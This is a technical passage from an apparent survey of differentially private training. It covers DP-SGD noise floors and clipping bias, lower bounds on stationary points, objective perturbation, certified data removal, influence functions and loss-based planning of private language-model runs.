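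*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reported a related effect in real networks. According to Koloskova and colleagues' summary, the gradients in private training did not shrink to zero, contrary to what exact convergence results assume. Classes with few examples also had larger gradients, so clipping removed more of their influence, and private training reduced their accuracy more. Both observations fit the example above, in which the minority's gradient is 11.5 at the resting point and clipping reduces it to 1.

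Removing the clipping bias would undo part of this effect. In the example, DiceSGD settles at x = 1, where the minority's loss is 32 again. But privacy itself causes some of the loss, because a group with few records can have only a limited influence on a private model, whatever the clipping method.

Later work has found that privacy noise can also cause problems when the data are unbalanced. Mukherjee and Liu describe a study of DP-Adam in which the noise dominated Adam's running average of squared gradients. As a result, Adam divided every weight's step by nearly the same number and no longer adapted to weights with unusually large or small gradients. A corrected version, DP-AdamBC, subtracts the known variance of the noise from that average, and it converged better on unbalanced datasets.

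## How small a gradient private training can reach

Privacy noise limits DP-SGD even without clipping bias. Suppose that no per-example gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C. Clipping then changes nothing, and the noisy gradient is correct on average. Much of the theory of private optimisation assumes such a limit, but real networks rarely have one. Shulgin notes that when developers can estimate a limit, it is often so high that the noise becomes excessive.

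### Why longer training needs more noise

Each step of DP-SGD releases a noisy gradient computed from the same data. If the weights hardly moved during 100 steps, an observer could average the 100 noisy gradients, which would preserve the gradient and make the noise ten times smaller. To keep that average as private as a single release, every step needs ten times as much noise. For a run of T steps, the standard deviation of the noise at each step therefore has to scale as √T, and its variance as T.

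Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization*, use a formula that also covers minibatches. For batches of b examples out of n, the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient needs a standard deviation of order

C · (√log(1/δ)/ε) · max(1/b, √T/n).

In long runs the √T/n term is larger, so the noise in the averaged gradient doesn't depend on the batch size. A smaller batch includes each example less often, so the sum needs less noise, but the sum is then divided by a smaller number, and the two effects cancel.

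In shorter runs the term 1/b dominates, because the noise must still hide a person's record in any step that includes it. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) makes this limit precise. If an epoch has M steps and a record appears in one of them, the record shifts that step's noisy gradient by 1/σ standard deviations, where σ is the noise multiplier. The largest of M standard Gaussian draws is typically about √(2 ln M), so the record stays hidden only if 1/σ is no larger than that. For M = 25,000, σ must be at least about 0.22, and for M = 25 million, at least about 0.17. Using smaller batches therefore hardly reduces the noise multiplier that privacy requires.

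### The noise floor

With full batches (b = n) there is no sampling noise, and the privacy noise follows √T/n. Over d weights, its mean squared length is, constants omitted, C²R²T, where

R = √(d · log(1/δ)) / (nε).

R grows with the size of the model and shrinks with more data or a weaker privacy guarantee. Let F again be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Using C²R²T as the noise variance in the standard theorem gives

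average of E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2F/(ηT) + LC²R² · ηT.

The learning rate and the number of steps now appear only as the product ηT. Raising it shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are equal when ηT = √(2F/L)/(CR), and the bound is then

2√(2FL) · CR.

This bounds the squared norm, so the guaranteed gradient norm is of order √R, or (√(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(1/2). It does not depend on T.

Take F = 2, L = 10, C = 1 and R = 0.01, and give each run the noise that its length requires:

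| Learning rate | Steps | Bound on the squared norm | Typical gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 632 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 6,320 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6,320 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

In ordinary training, a lower learning rate and a longer run reduce the error floor. In private training, the extra steps raise the noise at every step just enough to cancel this gain. If the learning rate stays the same, the extra steps make the convergence guarantee worse.

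Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Zhangs above) prove the same rate in *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* for a more general problem, in which one set of weights minimises a loss while another maximises it. They choose a number of steps of order 1/R, which matches the calculation above at the largest learning rate the theorem allows.

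Private training can add noise at one step and subtract part of it later, so that the errors partly cancel in the weights. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) proves a bound for methods that correlate noise this way. The bound also has one term that falls with ηT and another that grows with the learning rate, but the size of the second term depends on how well the correlations match the curvature of the loss.

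Reaching a good model in fewer steps also helps, because fewer steps need less noise. *DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) rescales the noisy gradients using a curvature estimate built from earlier noisy gradients, which uses no extra privacy budget. In federated experiments, the method needed about a fifth as many rounds as plain private gradient descent to reach 95% of the latter's final accuracy. By the √T rule, that would cut the noise needed by more than half. Their theorem still leaves a floor from clipping and noise.

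### Adding noise to changes in the gradient

Arora and colleagues improved the exponent of R from 1/2 to 2/3. Their method, Private SpiderBoost, computes a fresh noisy gradient only once every q steps. At the steps in between, it estimates how much the gradient has changed since the previous step, adds noise to that change and updates a running estimate. If every example's loss is L-smooth with L = 10, a step of length 0.001 changes no example's gradient by more than 0.01, so the change needs 100 times less noise than a gradient of length 1. The guaranteed gradient norm is of order

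(√(FLC) · R)^(2/3) + CR.

The first term usually dominates. The method is a private method related to the variance reduction that gave disappointing results in deep learning, but it compares gradients one step apart instead of up to an epoch apart. The proof uses a learning rate of 1/(2L), so it does not cover training at the edge of stability.

Arora and colleagues also gave an informal argument for why the 2/3 rate is hard to beat. If a private method uses the data only through noisy gradients and noisy gradient changes, then the more of them it requests, the noisier each one must be. Combining this with an existing limit on what any method can do with a given number of noisy gradients gives the 2/3 rate again. This suggests that a better rate requires a different way of using the data.

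The bound above gets smaller as F does, so Lowy, Ullman and Wright (2024), in *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately*, spend half the privacy budget finding a starting point with low loss and the other half running Arora and colleagues' method from there. For models with fewer than nε weights, this improves the rate to R · d^(1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. The starting point's loss must be within about d/(nε) of the minimum for this rate, and the known way to get that close on arbitrary losses takes exponential time, according to Ganesh, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited*. Lowy and colleagues also reach the rate R for losses that satisfy a generalised Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

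For general losses, 2/3 remains the usual benchmark. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, still call it the best known result and match it for training that guards against shifts in the data. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, match it and also rule out strongly negative curvature.

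Guarantees for the expected loss on new data are weaker. Arora and colleagues proved a bound of order n^(−1/3) + R^(1/2), and Ganesh and colleagues proposed n^(−1/3) + R^(3/7) for approximate second-order stationary points. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, showed that the second proof overlooked the randomness of gradients near saddle points. Their corrected method gives R^(2/5) instead of R^(3/7). In this method, the privacy noise that limits the gradient norm also pushes the weights off saddle points.

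### What no private method can beat

Arora and colleagues proved that no private method can guarantee a gradient norm below the order of C · min(1, R), even for convex losses. Their proof shows that finding a stationary point can be as hard as privately releasing the average of n data points:

1. Give each data point x the Huber loss, which is (L/2)‖w − x‖² for weights w within C/L of x and linear farther out. Its gradient is never longer than C.
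2. Place all the data points within C/(4L) of the origin. Near them, the training loss is a bowl whose lowest point is their average, and the gradient norm is L times the distance from that average.
3. A private method that reached a gradient norm of g there would locate the average to within g/L.
4. Earlier work shows that every private method must miss the average of some such dataset by at least the order of (C/L) · min(1, R). So g is at least of order C · min(1, R).
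5. Weights far from the data don't help, because the gradient norm there is at least C/2.

The limit on averages comes from an attack in which someone who knows a person's record compares it with the released average, coordinate by coordinate. Each comparison gives slight evidence that the record was in the data, but the evidence adds up over d coordinates.

"Worst case" here means that for each private method, there is some loss and dataset on which it does this badly, though other datasets may be easier. The upper bounds are also worst-case results because they hold for every loss that meets the assumptions, and a particular run can do much better than its guarantee. Nobody knows where between exponents 2/3 and 1 the best possible guarantee from an efficient method lies.

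Some models avoid the worst case because of their structure. If each per-example gradient has at most s nonzero entries, as in a table of word representations where each example uses only the rows for its own words, *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (2024) replaces d in the guarantee with about s · log(d/s). With d = 10 million and s = 1,000, that is about 9,200. For models that depend on the weights only through a weighted sum of the inputs, such as a final layer trained on fixed features, Arora and colleagues proved a bound of order (nε)^(−2/5) that doesn't depend on the number of weights.

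### An image model and VaultGemma

An image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on 50,000 images with δ = 0.00001, has

R = √(10,000,000 × 11.5)/(50,000 × ε),

or about 0.03 at ε = 8 and 0.2 at ε = 1. *VaultGemma* has about 1 billion weights, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so R is about 0.000006. VaultGemma has 100 times as many weights as the image model but about 250,000 times as many examples, and R grows only with the square root of the number of weights.

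The table gives the gradient norms for each exponent, in units of C, with constants omitted and F and L set so that they drop out:

| | Image model, ε = 8 | Image model, ε = 1 | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with exponent 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Guarantee with exponent 2/3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Lower bound | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.000006 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the lower bound is proved only for ε up to some constant, so it may not hold at ε = 8. An image model trained at ε = 1 can't expect a guarantee of a gradient much smaller than a fifth of the longest possible one. For VaultGemma, privacy alone would allow an extremely small gradient. But its actual training clipped gradients, so the clipping floor also applies, and it added far more noise than the theoretical minimum.

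As calculated earlier, VaultGemma's noise vector was about 0.04 C long at each step, more than 6,000 times the lower bound. Averaging over the run closes part of this gap, because the average of 100,000 independent noise vectors is about 316 times shorter than a single one, or about 0.00012 C.

The remaining factor of about 20 comes from the batch size and the omitted constants. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, or about four passes over the data, and at that point 1/b is about 80 times larger than √T/n. By the formula, the noise would start to grow as √T only after about 600 million steps, so VaultGemma's training stopped long before the noise floor derived above would apply. Training with full batches would have needed less noise but about 25,000 times as much computation per step.

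A noise vector of norm 0.04 C also raises the loss less than its length suggests. If the full-batch gradient norm were 0.01 C, the noise would be almost four times as long, but it is spread over a billion directions, and its standard deviation along the gradient is only 0.0000012 C. The step would still move downhill along the gradient almost exactly as far as it would without noise. The noise raises the loss through curvature in the other directions, and the standard theorem assumes the maximum curvature L in all of them. If only 1,000 directions had that curvature and the rest were flat, the noise would raise the loss a million times less than the theorem assumes.

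For large datasets, the lower bound can also be below what ordinary training reaches. ResNet-101 has about 45 million weights and ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so R is about 0.0024 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The clipping threshold would have to be at least 50 to leave most gradients unclipped, which puts the lower bound at about 0.12. The non-private run levelled off at 0.7, well above that bound, so privacy noise may not be what keeps such a network away from a stationary point.

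None of these figures bounds the loss, because a gradient can be large near the bottom of a steep parabola and tiny on a high plateau. The worst-case limit for the loss is much worse. Ganesh and colleagues cite nearly matching upper and lower bounds of order d/(nε) on the gap to the lowest training loss, measured relative to the most the loss can vary, which is C times the width of the region that the weights may occupy. For VaultGemma, d/(nε) is about 0.04. For the image model at ε = 8 it is 25, so the bound is far larger than any possible change in the loss. The worst-case theory therefore guarantees nothing about that model's loss, even though it can still guarantee a fairly small gradient.

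## Guarantees that depend on convergence

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee holds whether or not training converges, because it adds up a bound on the privacy loss from each step, and that bound doesn't depend on the current weights. A developer can stop after any step, and the total will include only the steps taken.

The total privacy loss is only as reliable as the loss assigned to each step. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that many implementations get the loss per step wrong because they divide the noisy sum by a number that depends on the data, such as the size of the sampled batch, while the standard analysis covers only the sum. Suppose full-batch training divides by the number of records, and one extra record raises it from 50,000 to 50,001. The noise on every coordinate then shrinks by one part in 50,000. Over 10 million weights, that is about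 as easy to detect as a shift of 0.09 standard deviations, and it adds to the privacy loss at every step. In their audits on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, without reference to the data, avoids the problem.

Some other guarantees hold only if training has nearly reached a stationary point, or if the distribution of the weights has nearly settled.

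### Noise in the loss instead of the gradients

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, add noise once, to the loss itself. Their method, objective perturbation, applies to linear models such as logistic regression. It draws a random vector b and releases the weights that minimise

f(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/n)⟨b, θ⟩,

where f is the average loss over n examples and λ sets the strength of the weight penalty. The proof needs feature vectors of length at most 1 and a convex, twice differentiable loss, with a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most c. For logistic regression, c is 1/4.

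The proof works backwards from the released weights. The gradient of the perturbed loss is zero at the exact minimum, so

b = −n(∇f(θ) + λθ).

For a given dataset, each possible release comes from exactly one noise vector b. Replacing one record removes a gradient of length at most 1 from the right-hand side and adds another, so the b needed for the same release changes by at most 2. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b with a probability density proportional to e^(−(ε′/2)‖b‖), so this change alters the density by a factor of at most e^(ε′).

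Replacing the record also changes the curvature of the loss, and therefore how densely the noise vectors are packed around a given release. This adds at most 2 log(1 + c/(nλ)) to the privacy loss. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.001, the increase is about 0.05, so a total of ε = 1 leaves 0.95 for ε′. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) shows that half this increase is enough.

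By the same equation, the gradient of the original loss, including its weight penalty, is −b/n at the released weights, where b is the noise that protects the data. The released model is therefore a stationary point of the perturbed loss but not of the original one. For a model with 100 weights and the values above, this gradient's typical length is about 0.02.

### Why stopping early breaks the proof

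If the optimiser stops before the minimum, the equation for b also includes the remaining gradient of the perturbed loss. This gradient depends on the data through the whole path of the weights, and the proof does not bound it. Several noise vectors might also lead to the same release.

Stopping before convergence can leave privacy intact or severely weaken it. For example, a model with one weight w might have the perturbed loss ½w² + sw + bw, where s depends on the data and b is the noise. The exact minimum is at w = −(s + b). Gradient descent from w = 0 with a learning rate of ½ reaches −(1 − 2^(−N))(s + b) after N steps. Stopping early scales s and b by the same factor, so it doesn't weaken privacy here.

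If training starts at w = b instead, the gradient is 2b + s, and one step leads to b − ½(2b + s) = −s/2. The noise has cancelled, so the release reveals s exactly. Watkins and Arora generalize this example by showing that a suitable learning rate produces the same cancellation after any chosen number of steps. A proof about the exact minimum applies equally to both starting points, because both runs would eventually reach the same minimum.

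Even an exact minimum isn't enough for the privacy guarantee if the loss has kinks. Suppose three people's records are 2, 5 and 9, and the loss, including a random term bw, is |w − 2| + |w − 5| + |w − 9| + bw. For any b between −1 and 1, the minimum is exactly 5, so releasing it reveals one person's record. In *Random Tilts to Find Stationary Points in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Areces, Duchi and Sommers (2026) use a similar random term to find nearly stationary points of convex losses with kinks, rather than for privacy. They note that the privacy argument fails there because of the kinks.

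### Approximate minima perturbation

Iyengar, Near and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, repair the proof by checking how close the optimiser has come to the minimum and adding noise to cover the remaining distance. Their method, approximate minima perturbation, works as follows:

1. Split the privacy budget into a part for the noise in the loss and a part for noise on the released weights.
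2. Choose a gradient tolerance τ without looking at the data.
3. Add a weight penalty and a random linear term to the loss, as in objective perturbation but with Gaussian noise.
4. Run any optimiser until the gradient norm of the perturbed loss is at most τ.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the resulting weights, in proportion to τ/λ, and release them.

The noise in step 5 works because the weight penalty gives the perturbed loss a curvature of at least λ in every direction. The gradient norm is therefore at least λ times the distance from the minimum, so weights with a gradient norm of at most τ lie within τ/λ of it. Step 3 already protects the exact minimum, and the noise in step 5 hides the small difference between that minimum and the computed weights.

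*Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (Redberg, Koskela and Wang, 2024) gives a newer bound that allows the leftover vector to change by up to 2τ/λ when one record changes. This is safer than the τ/λ that Iyengar and colleagues used, because the leftover vectors for two datasets can point in opposite directions.

The size of the second noise depends strongly on the tolerance τ. For logistic regression on 10,000 examples with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the settings Iyengar and colleagues recommend give λ of about 0.0005, with 1% of the privacy budget reserved for step 5. The second noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.015 per weight if τ = 10⁻⁸, and about 1.5 if τ = 10⁻⁶, which could easily swamp the model.

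Iyengar and colleagues reached a gradient tolerance of τ = 1/n² on every dataset they tried, using standard solvers that estimate curvature. The largest dataset had 19 million rows, 80% of them used for training, so τ was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to double-precision rounding error. Gradients this small are out of reach for the networks in the earlier sections, but linear models with a weight penalty are easier to optimize because they have a single minimum and, with a small enough step size, no edge of stability.

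*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) uses the same combination of noise in the loss and noise on the output, and needs on the order of n log n gradient evaluations. DP-SGD needs on the order of n² steps to reach the best possible guarantee on the training loss.

The privacy guarantee depends on the gradient tolerance and not on how the optimiser met it, so developers can try many learning rates on the perturbed loss without using more of the privacy budget, which they can't do with DP-SGD.

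Iyengar and colleagues also claimed that their guarantee covers every sufficiently smooth convex loss, not only linear models. Redberg and colleagues found a gap in earlier proofs that affects such claims. In a linear model, replacing a record changes the required noise vector only along the two feature vectors involved, which are fixed before the noise is drawn. In other models, the direction of the change depends on the released weights, and therefore on the noise. In the worst case, it lines up with the noise vector, whose length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, the main random term in the privacy loss could then be about 100 times larger.

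### Enough steps instead of a check

Watkins and Arora avoid the second noise. They run plain full-batch gradient descent on the perturbed loss of a linear model with a weight penalty, starting from a fixed public point, and release the weights after N steps. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so the leftover gradient shrinks geometrically. Once N passes a threshold that depends only on public quantities, different noise vectors within the relevant range always give different final weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues' argument then applies again, with a small correction that disappears as N grows.

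In their example, a logistic regression with 10,000 weights trains on a million records with λ = 0.01. The simplest form of the theorem requires 1,319 steps, each a full pass over the data, and a finer calculation lowers this to 519. Either run satisfies ε = 1 with δ below 10⁻⁷. No one has to measure the gradient, because strong convexity guarantees that it is small. The proof doesn't carry over to a deep network, because its loss isn't strongly convex.

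### Removing a person's data after training

People sometimes ask a company to delete their data, but retraining a model without one record takes a lot of computation. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) instead update the trained model and prove that the result is nearly indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense of differential privacy, from a model retrained without the record.

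Suppose that a linear model with a weight penalty has reached its exact minimum θ*, so that the gradients of all n examples, penalty included, sum to zero. Let v be the gradient of the example to remove, with its share of the penalty. The remaining gradients then sum to −v. Let H be the Hessian of the remaining examples' summed loss at θ*. A Newton step moves the weights to

θ* + H⁻¹v.

If the loss is quadratic, the step leads to the minimum of the loss on the remaining data. In the earlier example, the data points are −3, −3 and 9, and the model is at their mean, 1. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is −8 and H is 2, so the step moves the model to 1 − 4 = −3, the mean of the other two points.

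For other losses, the curvature changes along the way and leaves a small gradient. Let κ be the most by which the curvature of one example's loss can change per unit of distance. If no example's own gradient is longer than 1, the step has a length of at most 2/(λ(n − 1)), and the leftover summed gradient is at most

2κ/(λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, κ is about 0.096 when the feature vectors have length at most 1. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.19.

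This leftover gradient could reveal the deletion. Someone who knows the remaining data can compute its summed gradient at the released weights, which is zero for a retrained model but a short vector that depends on the deleted record for an updated one. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term during the original training, as in objective perturbation. The summed gradient is then a random vector in both cases, shifted by at most 0.19 after an update. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.84 per coordinate hides this shift at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. Hiding the record from the start would require hiding a shift of up to 2, which takes about ten times as much noise.

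The calculation assumes that the original training reached a stationary point. If training stopped with a summed gradient of length 0.5, a Newton step based only on v would carry that 0.5 over, more than doubling the total error. Errors also add up across deletions, so after enough of them the developer has to retrain. Guo and colleagues applied the method to deep learning by fixing a network's earlier layers and removing data only from a linear model trained on their output.

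### Influence functions

A related formula, the influence function, estimates how much a training example affected a model. Statisticians developed it for simple models, and machine learning researchers now use it to find mislabelled data and to trace a network's predictions to its training examples.

The derivation starts with a stationary point. Give one example x a little extra weight e, and let θ(e) be the weights that minimise f(θ) + e·ℓ(θ; x). At each such minimum,

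∇f(θ(e)) + e∇ℓ(θ(e); x) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to e at e = 0 gives Hθ′(0) + ∇ℓ(θ; x) = 0, where H is now the Hessian of the average loss, and so

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; x).

Removing one of N examples means setting e = −1/N, so the predicted change in the weights is H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; x)/N. For the data points −3, −3 and 9, the predicted weight after removing the 9 is about −1.67, down from 1, while the true weight is −3. The formula uses the curvature of all three examples, whereas the Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining two. With thousands of examples, this difference is usually small.

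The influence function formula comes from differentiating the condition that the gradient is zero, so the derivation fails when the gradient isn't zero. Suppose training on the same three points stopped at w = 2, where the average gradient is 1. The formula still gives a move to −0.33, but this estimates how the minimum of the tilted loss f(w) − w would move, because w = 2 minimizes that loss. In general, influence functions computed at weights with gradient g estimate how the minimum of f(θ) − ⟨g, θ⟩ would move, provided that the curvature is positive.

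In a large network, g can be far bigger than the effect under study. The ImageNet measurements reported earlier imply per-example gradient norms of roughly 50 for ResNet-101. One of the 1.28 million images therefore contributes about 0.00004 to the average gradient, whose norm was 0.7.

Inverting the Hessian also causes problems, because it multiplies the example's gradient by 10,000 along a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 and reverses the gradient's sign along a direction with slightly negative curvature. Practitioners usually prevent this by adding a constant to the curvature, which has the same effect as penalizing large moves from the current weights.

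In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. These come from training that hasn't converged, starting at the trained weights instead of retraining from scratch, the added penalty, the linear approximation, and solving the equation inexactly. They found that estimates for neural networks often match retraining poorly. But the estimates were often close to how the trained model would change if the weight of a single example changed while the network's weights and its other predictions were kept close to their current values.

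Answering that question doesn't require a stationary point, and the answer can still help find mislabelled or influential examples. But the answer is a poor substitute for retraining when someone needs to know what a model would have been had it not trained on a particular record, as in a deletion request. Retraining is also a noisy standard, since Lipton's networks ended far apart when only the order of the examples changed.

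### When only the final weights are public

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that an observer sees every noisy step, but developers often release only the final weights. In that case, the privacy loss can level off if the distribution of the weights converges and the influence of earlier steps gradually fades.

Consider full-batch noisy gradient descent on a parabola, where each step multiplies the weight by m = 1 − ηh, with h the curvature. Suppose that replacing a record shifts the gradient by a fixed amount Δ at every step, and that the noise has standard deviation s. I measure the cost by the squared shift divided by the noise variance, which is (Δ/s)² for one step and T(Δ/s)² for T published steps. If only the final weight is public, the cost is (Δ/s)² times

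(1 + m + … + m^(T−1))² / (1 + m² + … + m^(2(T−1))).

| Steps | All steps public | Final weight only, m = 0.9 | Final weight only, m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 199 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 199 |

The privacy loss approaches (1 + m)/(1 − m) because each step shrinks the influence of earlier gradients and adds fresh noise that masks it. Watkins and Arora, summarizing this research, describe a 2021 result by Chourasia and others that the privacy loss levels off exponentially fast for every smooth, strongly convex loss function. They also describe later work that extends the analysis to minibatches.

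Without strong convexity, the effect of earlier steps on the weights may never fade. If the loss is a straight line, m is 1 and the final weight adds up every shift, so it leaks exactly as much as all the steps together. Altschuler, Bok and Talwar proved that the leakage still levels off for smooth convex losses if the method keeps the weights within a bounded region.

A simplified version of the argument uses only the last k steps. When those steps begin, runs on the two datasets can be at most D apart, where D is the region's width. With a small enough learning rate, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two points farther apart. The noise at each of the k steps therefore has to hide at most D/k of the old gap plus a new shift of ηΔ. Choosing k = D/(ηΔ) makes the two parts equal, so the privacy loss at each of these steps is four times the usual amount, however many steps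 came before.

This bound helps only in very long runs. With a region of width 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 records whose gradients have length at most 1, Δ is 0.0002 and k is 500,000. The bound is tighter than ordinary accounting only after two million full passes over the data.

#### Non-convex losses

On a non-convex loss, gradient steps can push two runs apart and preserve evidence of a record used early in training. Suppose a record affects only the first of 50 steps, and each gradient step multiplies the distance between the runs with and without it by m. With m = 0.9, the final weight contains about six millionths of the evidence available after the first step. With m = 1, it contains a fiftieth. With m = 1.1, as can happen on a parabola that curves downwards, it contains 17%, and further steps hardly reduce this.

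In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss for which the final weights of DP-SGD leak as much as all the intermediate weights combined. Hiding the intermediate weights can therefore improve the guarantee only if the loss or the weights are restricted in some way.

Chien and Li showed in 2025 that privacy loss stops growing, even without convexity, if the weights stay in a bounded region and the distance they move limits how much the gradient can change. Watkins and Arora include this in their list of such results. The result is compatible with Annamalai's example because a bounded region limits how far apart two runs can drift.

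A bound on privacy loss can stop growing and still be too large to be useful. In the example with a region of width 10, the noise of the last step alone would hide any gap within the region, but the privacy loss would equal that of roughly 250 billion ordinary steps. Chien and Li's analysis is much finer than this, but whether it improves on ordinary accounting for a given network depends on the width of the region, the learning rate and the noise.

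An invariant measure for the weights, of the kind Zhang and colleagues studied, doesn't guarantee privacy either. Privacy requires the distributions of the weights with and without a person's record to be close, and training can reach a stable distribution in each case even if the two distributions are far apart.

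## Judging private training methods

DP-SGD protects privacy whether or not it converges, so convergence matters for it only if it leads to better models. One could argue that it doesn't, because ordinary networks such as ResNet-101 perform well although their gradients stay large. On this view, a private method's failure to get near a stationary point is not a flaw, since ordinary training doesn't get near one either.

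Gradients stay large for several reasons, and some are worse for the user than others. This transfer argument doesn't account for those differences, because it rests on two runs being alike if both end with a large gradient.

### Where the analogy fails

| What keeps the gradient large | Where it occurs | What a lower learning rate does |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large for the curvature | Ordinary and private training | Lowers the loss |
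| Weight decay in normalised layers | Ordinary and private training | Can raise the gradient norm further without harming the outputs |
| A budget that runs out | Ordinary and private training | Little, though more steps would lower the loss |
| Privacy noise | Private training | Lowers the loss, but extra steps need more noise |
| Clipping bias | Private training | Leaves the resting point where it is |

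The earlier example with data points −3, −3 and 9 shows the difference between the last two rows. With a clipping threshold of 1, the weight settles around −2.5, where the loss is 22.1, compared with a minimum of 16. Adding privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each averaged gradient makes the weight move randomly around −2.5. This raises the average loss by about 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.1, and by about 0.001 at 0.01. Lowering the learning rate therefore removes most of the loss that the noise adds, but none of the 6.1 that clipping adds.

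As with the subnetwork method in Shulgin's thesis, clipping bias changes the point that training approaches, while large steps only make the weights oscillate around that point.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real network, so a developer who sees the loss level off can't tell whether clipping has shifted the point where training settles. The developer can check by continuing from the same weights without noise, once with clipping and once without, and tuning the learning rate for each run. If the loss falls much further without clipping, then clipping had shifted that point. Neither continuation is private, so the check needs public data that resemble the private data.

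The transfer argument is right that a large gradient alone is poor evidence against a private method, but wrong that the cause is as harmless as in ordinary training.

### Good models despite heavy clipping

DP-SGD can train good models even with heavy clipping. In the GPT-2 experiments that Bu and colleagues collected, clipping shortened every gradient at every step, and the smallest thresholds worked best.

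This reply refutes the claim that clipping bias always ruins training. It doesn't show that the bias does little harm, because a good model might have been better without it. The error-feedback experiments described earlier suggest that the harm can be large, although part of the improvement in those experiments may come from comparison with an untuned baseline.

The developers of the SwiftKey phone keyboard measured the effect of clipping more directly, by training without noise at a range of thresholds (*Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, 2025). Lowering the threshold below 0.001 made the loss worse, and raising it above 0.1 hardly improved it. They chose 0.01 because a higher threshold would mainly have added noise. For this model, clipping did little damage over a wide range of thresholds. The worked example has no such range, because its loss rises steadily as the threshold falls below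 8.

Noise has a clearer effect on the speed of training. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) trained RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, using clipping thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10 as well as automatic clipping. Each private run had a matching run with the same clipping but no noise. Under every clipping setting, the private run had the higher validation loss at all eight checkpoints between steps 50 and 400, though the gaps narrowed later in training. Noise therefore slowed the runs, but the paper does not establish how much of the final difference in performance comes from clipping.

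### Planning a private run by its predicted loss

The developers of the largest private language models plan their runs by predicting the loss. McKenna and colleagues built the method on BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights:

1. They trained the models for up to 128,000 steps at 18 noise-batch ratios and also without noise, using three learning rates for the noisy runs.
2. They smoothed the measured losses so that the loss never rises with more steps or falls with more noise.
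3. They extended each curve beyond 128,000 steps by fitting the formula E + A/T^α to it.
4. They interpolated between the measurements, which gives a predicted loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio in the range.
5. For a given amount of computation, number of records and ε, they listed the possible combinations of model size, batch size and steps, calculated the noise-batch ratio that privacy requires for each, and picked the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

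No step involves a gradient norm. The method can rank training plans without knowing whether any of them would reach a stationary point.

The table gives the predicted loss once further computation brings almost no benefit. Each person contributes one sequence of text, and δ is 10⁻⁸.

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
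| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as raising ε from 4 to 64. The theoretical noise limits also depend on the product of the number of records and ε, although they concern the gradient norm rather than the loss.

For the same amount of computation, private training works best with smaller models than ordinary training does. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, while the usual rules for ordinary training recommend about 10 billion. The best private training setups also use between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of text per weight for ε between 1 and 10, whereas ordinary training works well with about 20.

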